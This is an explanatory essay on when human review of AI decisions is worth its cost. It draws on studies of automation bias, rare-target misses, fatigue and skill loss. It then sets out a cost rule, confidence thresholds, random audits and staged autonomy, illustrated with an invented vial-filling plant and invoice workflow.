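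The experiments in the meta-analysis date from before mid-2023, so most of the AI in them is now old. Newer studies show that reviewers can sometimes improve on an AI that is better than they are. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court papers met a list of legal requirements. Without help, they did worse than the AI on every requirement. With its help, they did better than the AI on most requirements and caught most of its mistakes. Some wrong recommendations misled people, but the correct ones helped more.

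That task is more like checking an invoice than inspecting glass. If the AI reports that a document has a signature, the reviewer can open the document and look for it.

People had less success with sleep recordings, in which specialists mark brief awakenings. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) found that specialists with AI typically did no better than the AI alone at identifying individual awakenings, though they often came closer to the right total. A correct total can mislead a factory, because inspectors who reject 500 vials from a batch with 500 defective ones may still have rejected some good vials and passed some defective ones.

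Sending people only the cases where the AI has low confidence doesn't guarantee an improvement either. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers gave people 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model was wrong on 76 of them. People working unaided answered only 19% of those 76 correctly. With help based on the model's top two answers, the figure was 25%, a difference that could be due to chance. A company that uses a confidence threshold to identify doubtful cases, such as the plant's "undecided" vials, still has to find someone who can resolve them.

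### Why reviewers miss errors

In a factory, the main obstacle to catching the AI's mistakes is probably that they are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searched cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. When people seldom find anything, they stop searching sooner and more readily answer "nothing there".

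The effect also occurs among radiologists at work. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe reported in 2013 that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in a set of mammograms when the researchers mixed the set into ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed only 12% when reading the same set in a session where half the mammograms showed cancer.

Factory inspectors may see defects far less often than the workers in the Siemens experiment, where one board in seven was defective. After the invented plant's camera has removed 490 of 500 defective vials, only about one in 9,650 accepted vials is defective. An inspector who spent ten seconds on each would find a defect at most once in about 27 hours, so staying alert would be much harder than it was for the Siemens workers. Even without an AI's answer to influence them, inspectors typically miss 20% to 30% of defects, according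 to a 2012 review of research on industrial inspection by Judi See of Sandia National Laboratories.

Seeing the AI's answer adds a different problem, automation bias, which psychologists studied long before current AI. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid that alerted them when a gauge needed attention. When the aid missed an event, those students responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. Students also followed wrong instructions from the aid when the gauges, which they knew were always right, contradicted it.

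The aid was a simple program and the students weren't pilots, but studies with newer AI find similar errors. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with lay people on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, 66% of the tutors' answers and 76% of the lay people's were also wrong. Both groups did better on the same questions without AI. The tutors' advantage disappeared when the AI also gave written reasons. This matters for language models because they can write plausible reasons for almost anything.

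A related mechanism is anchoring, in which a person's judgement shifts towards the first answer she sees. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. Anchoring can affect even a conscientious reviewer, because she looks for evidence that fits the answer she already has.

Reviewers also catch fewer mistakes when disagreeing with the AI takes more effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, participants who had to correct the AI errors they flagged were less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. If an inspector has to fill in a defect report for each vial she rejects, she has a small incentive to judge a crack to be a scratch. The plant could instead let her reject the vial with one click and have someone else write the report.

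Fatigue makes reviewers worse at catching mistakes. Norman Mackworth showed in the 1940s that people watching for rare movements of a clock hand missed more of them after the first half hour. One of Müller and colleagues' participants fell asleep while looking for broken chocolate and had to be replaced. Time pressure probably has a similar effect, since a hurried reviewer has less time to look beyond the AI's answer. Six of the 56 workers who started the Siemens experiment didn't finish within the 35-minute limit. But neither the chocolate experiment nor the Siemens one varied the time limit, so they don't show how many errors a slower pace would prevent.

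AI can reduce fatigue by giving people less to look at, but this may also leave them less able to catch its mistakes. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a pilot at a kitchen hood factory, where a robot arm with a camera took over much of the inspection. Operators looked at the component 82% fewer times. The system for finding surface defects was about 85% accurate. Most of its errors were false alarms on white hoods, and false alarms are safer than missed defects. The pilot's measurements don't show whether operators who look less often would notice a defect that the camera missed.

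### Do inspectors lose their skill?

Bainbridge based her 1983 argument about lost skills on process control, not AI. The clearest recent measurement of this loss comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards.

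The drop is large for doctors with that much experience, and it appeared within months. But the researchers didn't assign doctors to AI at random, and the patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods. The study supports Bainbridge's concern but doesn't show how much of the decline the AI caused.

There is less evidence from factories. In *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) held workshops and interviews with car, aerospace and coatings companies and found that the loss of human expertise was a major concern. They didn't measure whether inspectors had become worse. In *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect*, Passalacqua, Pellerin and colleagues studied training for manufacturing work and found that people gained more skill training with partial automation than with full automation. This finding is about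 people first learning a task, so it doesn't show whether experienced inspectors lose their skill.

The risk of inspectors losing the skill to check vials by eye depends on whether the plant will need it. If the plant can wait for a broken camera to be repaired, it matters little that nobody can inspect 50,000 vials by eye, but it matters much more if inspectors have to judge the undecided vials every day or label the photographs that train the next camera. New staff are a particular problem because they may never have inspected vials without the AI, and so never learned the skill.

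### Reliable automation and informed people

When the automation in a control room is reliable, people and automation together tend to perform better as the automation does more of the work, and a person who intervenes in a routine task may add only delay and error. This is strong evidence against requiring human approval as a general precaution.

Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis and found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but made people worse at coping when the automation failed. The harm was greatest when a system moved from analysing information to choosing the action.

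Which of the two effects is larger depends on how often the automation fails. Suppose that fuller automation at the invented plant prevents two errors in every 100 routine cases but causes 40 more errors in every 100 cases where it fails. It reduces total errors if it fails in fewer than one case in 21. If an error during a failure does ten times as much harm as a routine error, fuller automation reduces total harm only if it fails in fewer than about one case in 200. Many industrial systems are more reliable than that, so the best response to a weak reviewer is often to improve the automation and fit an independent safeguard.

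People can still improve on reliable software when they have information it lacks. Jiankun Sun and colleagues (2022) studied warehouse workers at Alibaba, whose software told them which box to use for each order. Workers sometimes chose another box because they noticed something missing from the software's data, such as that an item would fold. At other times they took a larger box because the recommended one was hard to pack. The researchers learned to predict when workers would switch boxes and adjusted the recommendations, which reduced switching and packing time.

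The packers had the item in their hands, whereas the Siemens workers were looking at the same photograph as the AI and could add only better judgement. A plant that wants useful disagreement should therefore give reviewers a source of evidence besides the AI's picture, such as a microscope, a leak test or a conversation with the operator.

### How far the results carry over to factories

The direction of these effects is more likely than their size to hold in manufacturing. Both volunteers and practising radiologists miss more targets when targets are rare, so vial inspectors probably do too. But the 30% miss rate from either study is not a reliable estimate for a filling line, where the defects, lighting and time per item are all different.

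Results from aviation apply more directly to process operators than to inspectors. Like Skitka's students, an operator who watches the solvent process has gauges, alarms and an automated system that may fail to report something. Unlike them, he has years of training and could be hurt by a mistake. This may make him more careful, though experience and personal risk didn't prevent the Bayer CropScience accident.

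Medicine offers better evidence about experts, but their incentives differ from those of factory workers. Senoner and colleagues suggest that radiologists report doubtful lesions because missing one is worse than a false alarm. On average, the radiologists detected 90% of lesions, compared with 71% for the AI alone, but raised more false alarms. A production worker who has to meet an output target may instead approve doubtful items.

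Almost all of these experiments also last an hour or two, so they may understate boredom and loss of skill, which build up over months, as well as what people learn about a system's weaknesses. An operator who has worked beside the same camera for a year may know that it struggles with white hoods, which a volunteer could not learn in 30 minutes.

### Which remedies work

Tests of having reviewers judge a case before seeing the AI's answer have had mixed results. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked veterinary radiologists to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The radiologists then agreed with the AI less often, whether its advice was right or wrong. The extra step didn't lengthen the task. In the sleep study, using the AI as a later quality-control step worked comparatively well. For the plant, judging first seems worthwhile where reviewers are about as good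 as the AI or have evidence of their own. Where the AI is clearly better, judging first may just make reviewers defend worse answers.

**Planted defects.** Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that people kept missing rare targets despite several attempts to correct the problem. A short burst of practice with common targets and immediate feedback did help, and the improvement lasted into later periods when targets were rare again. Airports use a related method, in which software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

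The plant could measure how well inspectors detect cracks by inserting photographs of cracked vials into their queue. This is safer than planting real cracked vials, which someone might forget to remove. If an inspector catches 40 of 50 planted cracks, her true detection rate for cracks like those is probably between 67% and 89%. The estimate will be too high if the planted cracks are easier to see than real ones, so the photographs should include cracks that the camera missed.

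Managers should score reviewers on these known answers, not on how often they agree with the AI. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers followed AI advice less when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. To reduce the other workers' reliance to the same level, the researchers had to overrule a random 14% of the recommendations those workers had accepted. Letting evaluators see how much inspectors rely on the AI could, like a target for overrides, lead inspectors to reject good vials.

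Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest didn't show the usual decline. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who oversee AI agents, but they didn't test this. Rotation is easy enough to try and should help with fatigue, but it can't help an inspector find a crack that is too faint for anyone to see.

**Showing uncertainty.** The score in the Siemens experiment was a simple way to show uncertainty, and workers who had only the score did worse than the AI alone. A more promising approach is for the AI to ask for help when it is likely to be wrong. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* compared two image classifiers that were both 80% accurate. People were less likely to rely too much or too little on the one that was better at assessing its own competence. Only eight people took part in each of the two rounds,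 so the result supports running a larger trial more than buying such a system. Oppermann and colleagues suggest that whenever the AI is unsure, it should show similar past cases with the labels that both the AI and inspectors gave them, but they haven't yet tested whether this helps.

**Better knowledge of the task.** In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), testers looked for visual defects in video games. AI help improved their detection of subtle defects, but the AI's wrong descriptions lowered their accuracy. Also giving them detailed information about the defects partly offset this harm. In a plant, the equivalent would be photographs that show how to tell a scratch from a crack.

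A second reviewer adds less if each reviewer relaxes because the other is there. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch tested this in 2023 with 42 people who searched images of circuit boards for defects. Half of them believed a robot had already checked the boards. Of five defects the robot had missed, people with the robot found 3.3 on average, and people working alone found 4.2. Both groups looked at the boards for about the same time, so the people with the robot had apparently paid less attention to what they saw.

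The result supports keeping the two checks separate, as in the hose example, and preferably using a different method for each. A leak test that misses 10% of cracked vials, for reasons unrelated to the first check's misses, is likely to catch more of the remaining cracked vials than another inspector looking at the same screen.

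## How much oversight is worth its cost?

A review is worthwhile when the losses it prevents outweigh the reviewer's time, the delay, and the damage from wrongly overruling the AI. At the invented plant, reviewing every invoice is not worthwhile, but an extra check on each batch clearly is. This comparison matters only where the law leaves a choice. The plant must have the quality unit review a batch and the Qualified Person certify it, however much it could save by skipping either step.

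### A rule for adding a review

Suppose the AI is wrong in a share p of cases and each error costs L. Without a review, the plant loses p·L per case on average. With a review, it pays for the reviewer's time (c) and the delay (w) in every case. If the reviewer catches a share d of the errors, the ones she misses still cost p·(1−d)·L. She also overrules a share f of the AI's correct outputs, at a cost of M each time, which adds (1−p)·f·M. The review pays if all this comes to less than p·L, which simplifies to:

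p·d·L > c + w + (1−p)·f·M

The left side is the loss the review prevents, and the right side is what the review costs. The table applies the rule to two cases, with delay and wrong overrides set to zero for now.

| | Invoice | Batch |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate (p) | 1% | 0.5% |
| Share of errors the reviewer catches (d) | 60% | 60% |
| Loss from one error (L) | €400 | €2 million |
| Loss prevented per review (p·d·L) | €2.40 | €6,000 |
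| Cost of one review (c) | €3 | €500 |

Reviewing an invoice takes a clerk four minutes and costs €3, which is 60 cents more than the review saves on average. It would break even if the AI were wrong in 1.25% of cases, if an error cost €500, or if clerks caught 75% of the errors.

The batch review, in which a microbiologist checks the AI's analysis of the production data, is additional to the reviews required by law. In one batch in 200, or about one a year, the AI overlooks a serious fault that the required reviews would also miss, and the plant has to recall the batch. The extra review would pay for itself even if this happened only once in 2,400 batches.

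*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives a shorter rule for software that reads financial documents. The rule uses a single rate for all errors that remain after review, whether the reviewer missed them or introduced them. One rate is easier to estimate, but it treats both kinds of error as equally costly. Paying a fraudster usually costs far more than holding an honest invoice for a day, so it seems worth using a separate rate for each.

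The same calculation can be done in hours. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which a full check of a draft took 27 minutes and an error that got through meant ten hours of lost time, so checking saved time once more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. The reviewer was itself an AI model, so the test is weak evidence about human reviewers. But it also compared a cheaper model plus a review with a stronger model alone. Neither let an error through on 20 sets of documents, and the cheaper model with review cost 2.2 times as much. A company that is about to hire reviewers should first find out what a better model would cost.

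### Delay and wrong overrides

Even small values of w and f can make a review cost more than it saves. Suppose the AI is wrong on 2% of invoices from new suppliers, and reviewing each invoice costs €3 and prevents an average loss of €4.80. The review also makes the plant miss some early-payment discounts, which costs an average of €1 per invoice. Clerks wrongly hold 3% of the correct invoices, and each of these costs €50 in phone calls and late fees, which adds €1.47 per invoice. The full cost is €5.47 per invoice, which is more than the loss prevented.

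The batch review is still worthwhile at a higher cost. If it delays each batch by a day, at a cost of €1,500, and leads the plant to destroy 1% of its good batches, at €200,000 each, the full cost is €3,990 per batch, which is still below €6,000. If the plant destroys about 2% of its good batches, the review is no longer worth its cost, so the plant needs to know how often its microbiologist raises a false alarm as well as how often she finds a real fault.

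When waiting for human approval causes harm, that harm can outweigh every other factor in deciding whether to require it. If a robot's emergency stop had to wait for approval, a technician could lose an arm.

### When averages mislead

The rule compares averages, and an average is a poor guide to a loss that the company might not survive. Suppose an explosion would cost €50 million and the plant's engineers put its probability at one in 10,000 a year. The average loss is €5,000 a year, so a check costing €6,000 a year would not be worth it even if it always prevented the explosion. If the true probability is one in 1,000, the average loss is €50,000 and the same check is well worth its cost. Explosions are too rare for a plant's records to show which probability is right, and most people would object to including workers' lives in the calculation. For such losses it makes more sense to set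 a maximum frequency, as the plant did for its solvent vessel, and then choose the cheapest arrangement that stays below it.

Lonkar similarly proposes setting a separate maximum error rate for each critical item in a document, such as amounts and account numbers. This prevents a good overall score from masking a failure on one item, as the camera's overall score masked its failure on hairline cracks.

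An average error rate can also be misleading when errors share a cause. A rate of 1% over a year could mean 30 wrong invoices every month, or none for eleven months and 360 in the twelfth, after a faulty update. In that month the AI is wrong 12% of the time, and each €3 review prevents an average loss of €28.80. The plant would do best to review very few invoices for most of the year and all of them in the bad month, but it can do this only if it notices that errors have risen.

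Human review can also fail when the AI's output and the check on it depend on the same flawed source. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes a system for transcribing historical documents in which people used disagreements between AI models to find errors. Two errors remained, both caused by print that was hard to read. In one, an accent had faded to a dot and two models left it out, so the person saw no disagreement and accepted the result. A clerk who checks an AI's reading against the same blurred scan has a similar problem, and would do better to check it against the order.

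### How many reviewers does it take?

Even a review that should save more than it costs will fail if nobody has time to do it. Suppose inspectors take 15 seconds to recheck each of the 3,475 vials that the camera rejects from two batches. That is about 14.5 hours of work, or 29 hours a week for the plant's four batches. If inspectors alternate between half an hour of rechecking and half an hour of other work to stay alert, the plant has to schedule 58 inspector hours a week.

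The cost rule is another reason to doubt this recheck. At €45 an hour, inspecting the rejects from two batches costs about €650, and it can recover up to 2,985 good vials worth €4 each, or €11,940. But it also returns about 25 defective vials to the batches. The recheck pays only if those vials do less than about €450 of harm each on average, and one infected patient could cost far more than the recheck saves.

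According to *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), the number of outputs multiplied by the time each review needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. If the plant schedules 10 hours for 14.5 hours of review, either about a third of the vials go unchecked or each gets about 10 seconds instead of 15. Naito cites research finding that patent examiners searched less and granted more patents after a promotion reduced their hours per application, and that those patents were less valid on average.

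Naito's argument concerns places such as patent offices and courts, where anyone can submit as much as AI lets them write, and the workload can exceed what any plausible number of new staff could handle. A factory decides how many vials it fills, so most of its inspection work doesn't grow this way. Its AI agents are closer to Naito's case because they can produce proposals faster than anyone can read them. The plant could cap the number of proposals an agent may have waiting for approval.

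Reviewers also need spare time, because queues lengthen sharply when reviewers have little of it. If invoices arrive at random and reviews take four minutes on average but vary widely, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of 16 minutes for a clerk who is busy 80% of the time. The wait rises to 36 minutes at 90% and 76 minutes at 95%.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use this theory to model what busy reviewers do. Every minute spent on one output delays all the others in the queue, so a sensible reviewer checks only those whose risk of error justifies the delay. When the queue grows, she lets riskier outputs through and spends less time on each one she does check. In one of their examples, risky outputs become more common, and the risk at which she starts checking rises from about 11% to 33%. She therefore catches a smaller share of the errors just when the AI is making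 more of them. They did not measure this in a workplace. Their result doesn't depend on carelessness, so telling reviewers to try harder would not fix the problem.

In the model, AI can also reduce the average time spent on a task while making tasks wait longer. A task takes an hour by hand. With AI, it takes half an hour to review, but 15% of outputs contain an error that later needs a long repair, which raises the average to 51 minutes. These occasional repairs delay the tasks behind them, so waits are longer with AI unless manual work would keep the team busy more than about 76% of the time.

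### Which outputs should people review?

Suppose the plant had no €2,000 limit on automatic payments and could choose which of its 3,000 monthly invoices clerks review. The AI gets 30 invoices wrong, at an average loss of €400 each. Of these errors, 18 are among the 300 invoices with the lowest confidence scores. Only 3 are among the 300 largest invoices, but those cost €2,200 each. The AI's confidence is unrelated to an invoice's size. As before, clerks catch 60% of the errors they see, and each review costs €3.

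| What clerks review | Invoices | Errors caught | Loss prevented | Cost of review | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3,000 | 18 | €7,200 | €9,000 | −€1,800 |
| The 300 with the lowest confidence | 300 | about 11 | €4,320 | €900 | €3,420 |
| 300 at random | 300 | about 2 | €720 | €900 | −€180 |
| The 300 largest | 300 | about 2 | €3,960 | €900 | €3,060 |
| Lowest confidence, largest, and 100 of the rest at random | 670 | about 12 | about €5,960 | €2,010 | about €3,950 |

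Reviewing every decision catches the most errors, but it loses money and would take 200 hours a month, more than one full-time clerk can work. Choosing which decisions to review by the AI's confidence finds many small errors, while choosing them by size finds a few large ones.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows how to choose which cases to review when there are too few reviewers. They should take the cases with the largest expected saving, which is the probability of an error times its cost, minus the full cost of review. Each additional reviewer then saves less than the one before.

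The cost of an error depends on what the AI decided. Yu and colleagues tested their method on a model that predicts when a river becomes too warm for salmon. They assumed that missing a warm day costs as much as 100 reviews and a false alarm as much as three. With a perfect reviewer, a "safe" prediction is then worth reviewing if its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, but a "too warm" prediction only if it exceeds 33%. The plant should likewise require much more confidence from its camera to accept a vial than to reject one. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) uses two thresholds in this way, so people see only the cases in between, like the plant's "undecided" vials.

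A more elaborate estimate of risk isn't always better. Yu and colleagues combined six signals, including disagreement between models, into an estimate that ranked the model's errors slightly better than its own confidence did. But a simple confidence rule led to lower costs, equivalent to 0.42 reviews a day compared with 0.57 for the combined estimate.

### Choosing a threshold

A plant can choose its threshold by deciding how many errors it will tolerate among the outputs nobody reviews. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) does this for invoices and order forms. It tests thresholds on documents that the developers set aside, and picks one that keeps the error rate among accepted fields within the chosen limit, with a stated level of confidence. This works as long as new documents resemble the ones in the test.

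An untuned threshold can send almost every decision to human review. In a test of software that classifies surface defects, *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) reports that a threshold of 0.90 sent 237 of 270 images to reviewers. These included both of the images the software had misclassified, which works out to about 118 reviews per error. Even if reviewers caught every error, this much review would save money only if an error cost more than about 118 times as much as a review.

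A small change in confidence scores can also greatly change how many decisions need review. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) describes a case where a model's answers to maths problems needed a score of 0.9 to go through without review. An adjustment to the scores lowered the highest one from 0.900015 to 0.899516, and the share of answers that went through fell from 73% to zero. If this happened to the plant's invoice software, the clerks would have to review all 3,000 invoices a month instead of 810. Anyone who changes how the software calculates confidence should work out the new number of reviews before the change goes live.

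### Why random samples are still necessary

In the invented example, 12 of the 30 errors are on invoices that the AI reads with high confidence. Clerks who see only low-confidence invoices will miss these 12. For example, the AI might read a clearly printed account number correctly but fail to detect that it belongs to a fraudster.

The plant also can't learn the AI's error rate, p, from the low-confidence invoices alone, because finding that 6% of them are wrong gives it no information about the other 2,700. A random sample is the only one of these strategies that gives an unbiased estimate of p, so it is worth including even though it loses a little money.

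*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an automatic rule. An expert reviews every output below a confidence threshold and spot-checks a random share of the others. Suppose the share is 5%, and the plant wants no more than 10% of the AI's errors to escape review. Each error found in a spot check represents about 20 among the confident outputs, so the rule raises the threshold by a large step and the expert reviews more outputs. Each error found below the threshold lowers it by 1/170 of that step.

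Gibbs and colleagues prove that this keeps the share of unreviewed errors close to the target without any assumptions about the AI. But they assume that the expert is always right, and the plant's clerks sometimes make mistakes. The guarantee is also weak when errors are rare. After a year and 360 errors, it would still allow the share to differ from the target by more than five percentage points.

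Sampling is slow for the same reason. If auditors check 100 random invoices a month and find 12 errors in a year, the true error rate is probably between about 0.5% and 1.7%. The break-even rate for reviewing every invoice is 1.25%, which falls within that range, so a year of audits would not settle whether to do it. This matters less if the true rate is close to break-even, because reviewing every invoice then costs nearly the same as not doing so.

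Checking cases that the AI considers safe also protects a company if the AI performs worse than expected. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of food benefit payments in the United States. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could have detected, reviewing just the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target error rate. Adding ordinary reviews of unflagged cases raised that number to 25.

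### Giving the AI more authority in stages

A new system has no record from which to estimate p, d or f, but a plant can build one by widening the AI's authority in stages.

| Stage | Who decides | What the plant learns |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Clerks, who don't see the AI's answers | How often the AI is wrong (p) |
| Approval of each output | Clerks, who see the AI's answers | How many errors they catch (d), how often they overrule correct answers (f), and what review and delay cost (c and w) |
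| Exceptions only | The AI, except on doubtful or high-value invoices | Whether the threshold works |
| Audit | The AI, within a defined class of invoices | Whether the error rate has changed |

Lonkar recommends a similar sequence, starting with a silent trial in which the software's results are not used. When the clerks and the AI disagree during the trial, someone has to check which was right, because the clerks will make some of the errors.

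The length of the trial depends on the error rate the plant wants to rule out and on how many errors occur. If the AI were wrong 1% of the time, the chance of n correct answers in a row would be 0.99 to the power n, which falls below 5% at n = 299. About 300 cases without an error therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 error-free cases. If one error occurs, the plant needs about 473 cases in total to show that the rate is below 1%.

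However, an error-free trial is a strict test. An AI with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would have only about a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without an error. A larger trial that allows a few errors would be wiser, with the number allowed set before the trial starts.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Lonkar points out that invoices that share a supplier's layout are not independent, because software that reads one correctly will probably read them all correctly. In the worst case, 300 invoices from ten suppliers count as only ten cases, and ten correct answers show only that the error rate is below about 26%.

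The plant receives 300 invoices in about three days but would need a year and a half to fill 300 batches. Staged trials therefore suit frequent decisions. For rare ones, the evidence would arrive too slowly, and the product or the software would probably have changed by then.

An AI's good record on one kind of decision is not evidence that it will do well on another. An executive at Palo Alto Networks, which sells network security software, told Manufacturing Today that most customers at first let AI agents only recommend changes to security rules, and that some later stop requiring approval for a defined class of decisions. According to the article, ranking security alerts well does not qualify an agent to change network rules that could cut off production equipment. Manufacturers also don't have to drop approval for every kind of decision. Bosch and colleagues argue that more autonomy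 is not better in itself, and that an AI's authority should match the safeguards around it.

### When authority should return to people

Like the camera, the invoice agent needs a list of events that suspend its authority, because staff under pressure will find reasons to carry on. The list might include these:

- Someone changes the model, its instructions, the scanning software or the confidence threshold. Lonkar would require new tests after any of these, since each can alter the result.
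- A supplier starts using a new layout, or scans become noticeably worse. The AI loses authority only over the invoices affected.
- The AI pays a wrong bank account. One such error is enough to stop automatic payments until someone has found the cause.
- The monthly audit of 100 random invoices finds four or more errors.
- An invoice's figures don't add up, or its currency is unknown. Only that invoice goes to a clerk.

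The audit limit has to balance false alarms against slow detection. If the AI's error rate stays at 1%, four or more errors will turn up by chance in about one month in 54. If a faulty update raises the rate to 12%, the audit will almost certainly reveal it within the month. But if the rate rises slowly to 3%, the audit has only about a 35% chance of raising the alarm each month, so the plant should also add up the results over several months. In a comparable COSO example, a company retrains its sales forecasting model or goes back to the previous version if forecasts miss by more than a set tolerance for two periods in a row.

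Returning decisions to people works only if there are enough people to make them. Yu and colleagues gave their river model a fallback that sent unfamiliar cases to a reviewer. At ten other river stations, it sent every case. This was the cheapest policy at eight of them, but only if reviewers were assumed to be perfect and unlimited in number.

The plant has neither. If its camera failed, inspecting a week's vials by eye would take hundreds of hours, so the fallback should be to stop the filling line or store the vials until engineers repair the camera. Invoices are easier because most are not due for weeks. Clerks can deal with the most urgent and hold the rest for a few days.

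### What companies have measured

Published figures from factories are scarce, and most come from the people who built or bought the system. *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (2026) describes an AI system for inspecting vials. In its developers' tests, it classified 98.7% of vials correctly, or 97.6% if good and defective vials count equally. Results in routine production may differ. To pass its acceptance test, the machine has to do at least as well as human inspectors on the same set of vials. It examines each vial ten times and has to be right at least seven times.

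Applying the cost rule requires knowing which errors the system makes, as well as its accuracy. At 98.7% accuracy, it would misjudge 1,300 of 100,000 vials. Rejecting 1,300 good vials would waste €5,200 worth of product, but passing even a few dozen defective ones could put patients at risk.

Other figures measure saved work. Siemens reports about 30% fewer X-ray tests at its electronics plant in Amberg, Germany, where a model predicts from production data which circuit boards need one. The researchers who ran the kitchen hood pilot found that operators had to look at the component far less often. Savings like these reduce c. To find out whether the remaining review is worth its cost, a factory also needs to count the faulty boards that skipped the X-ray and the bad hoods that nobody looked at.
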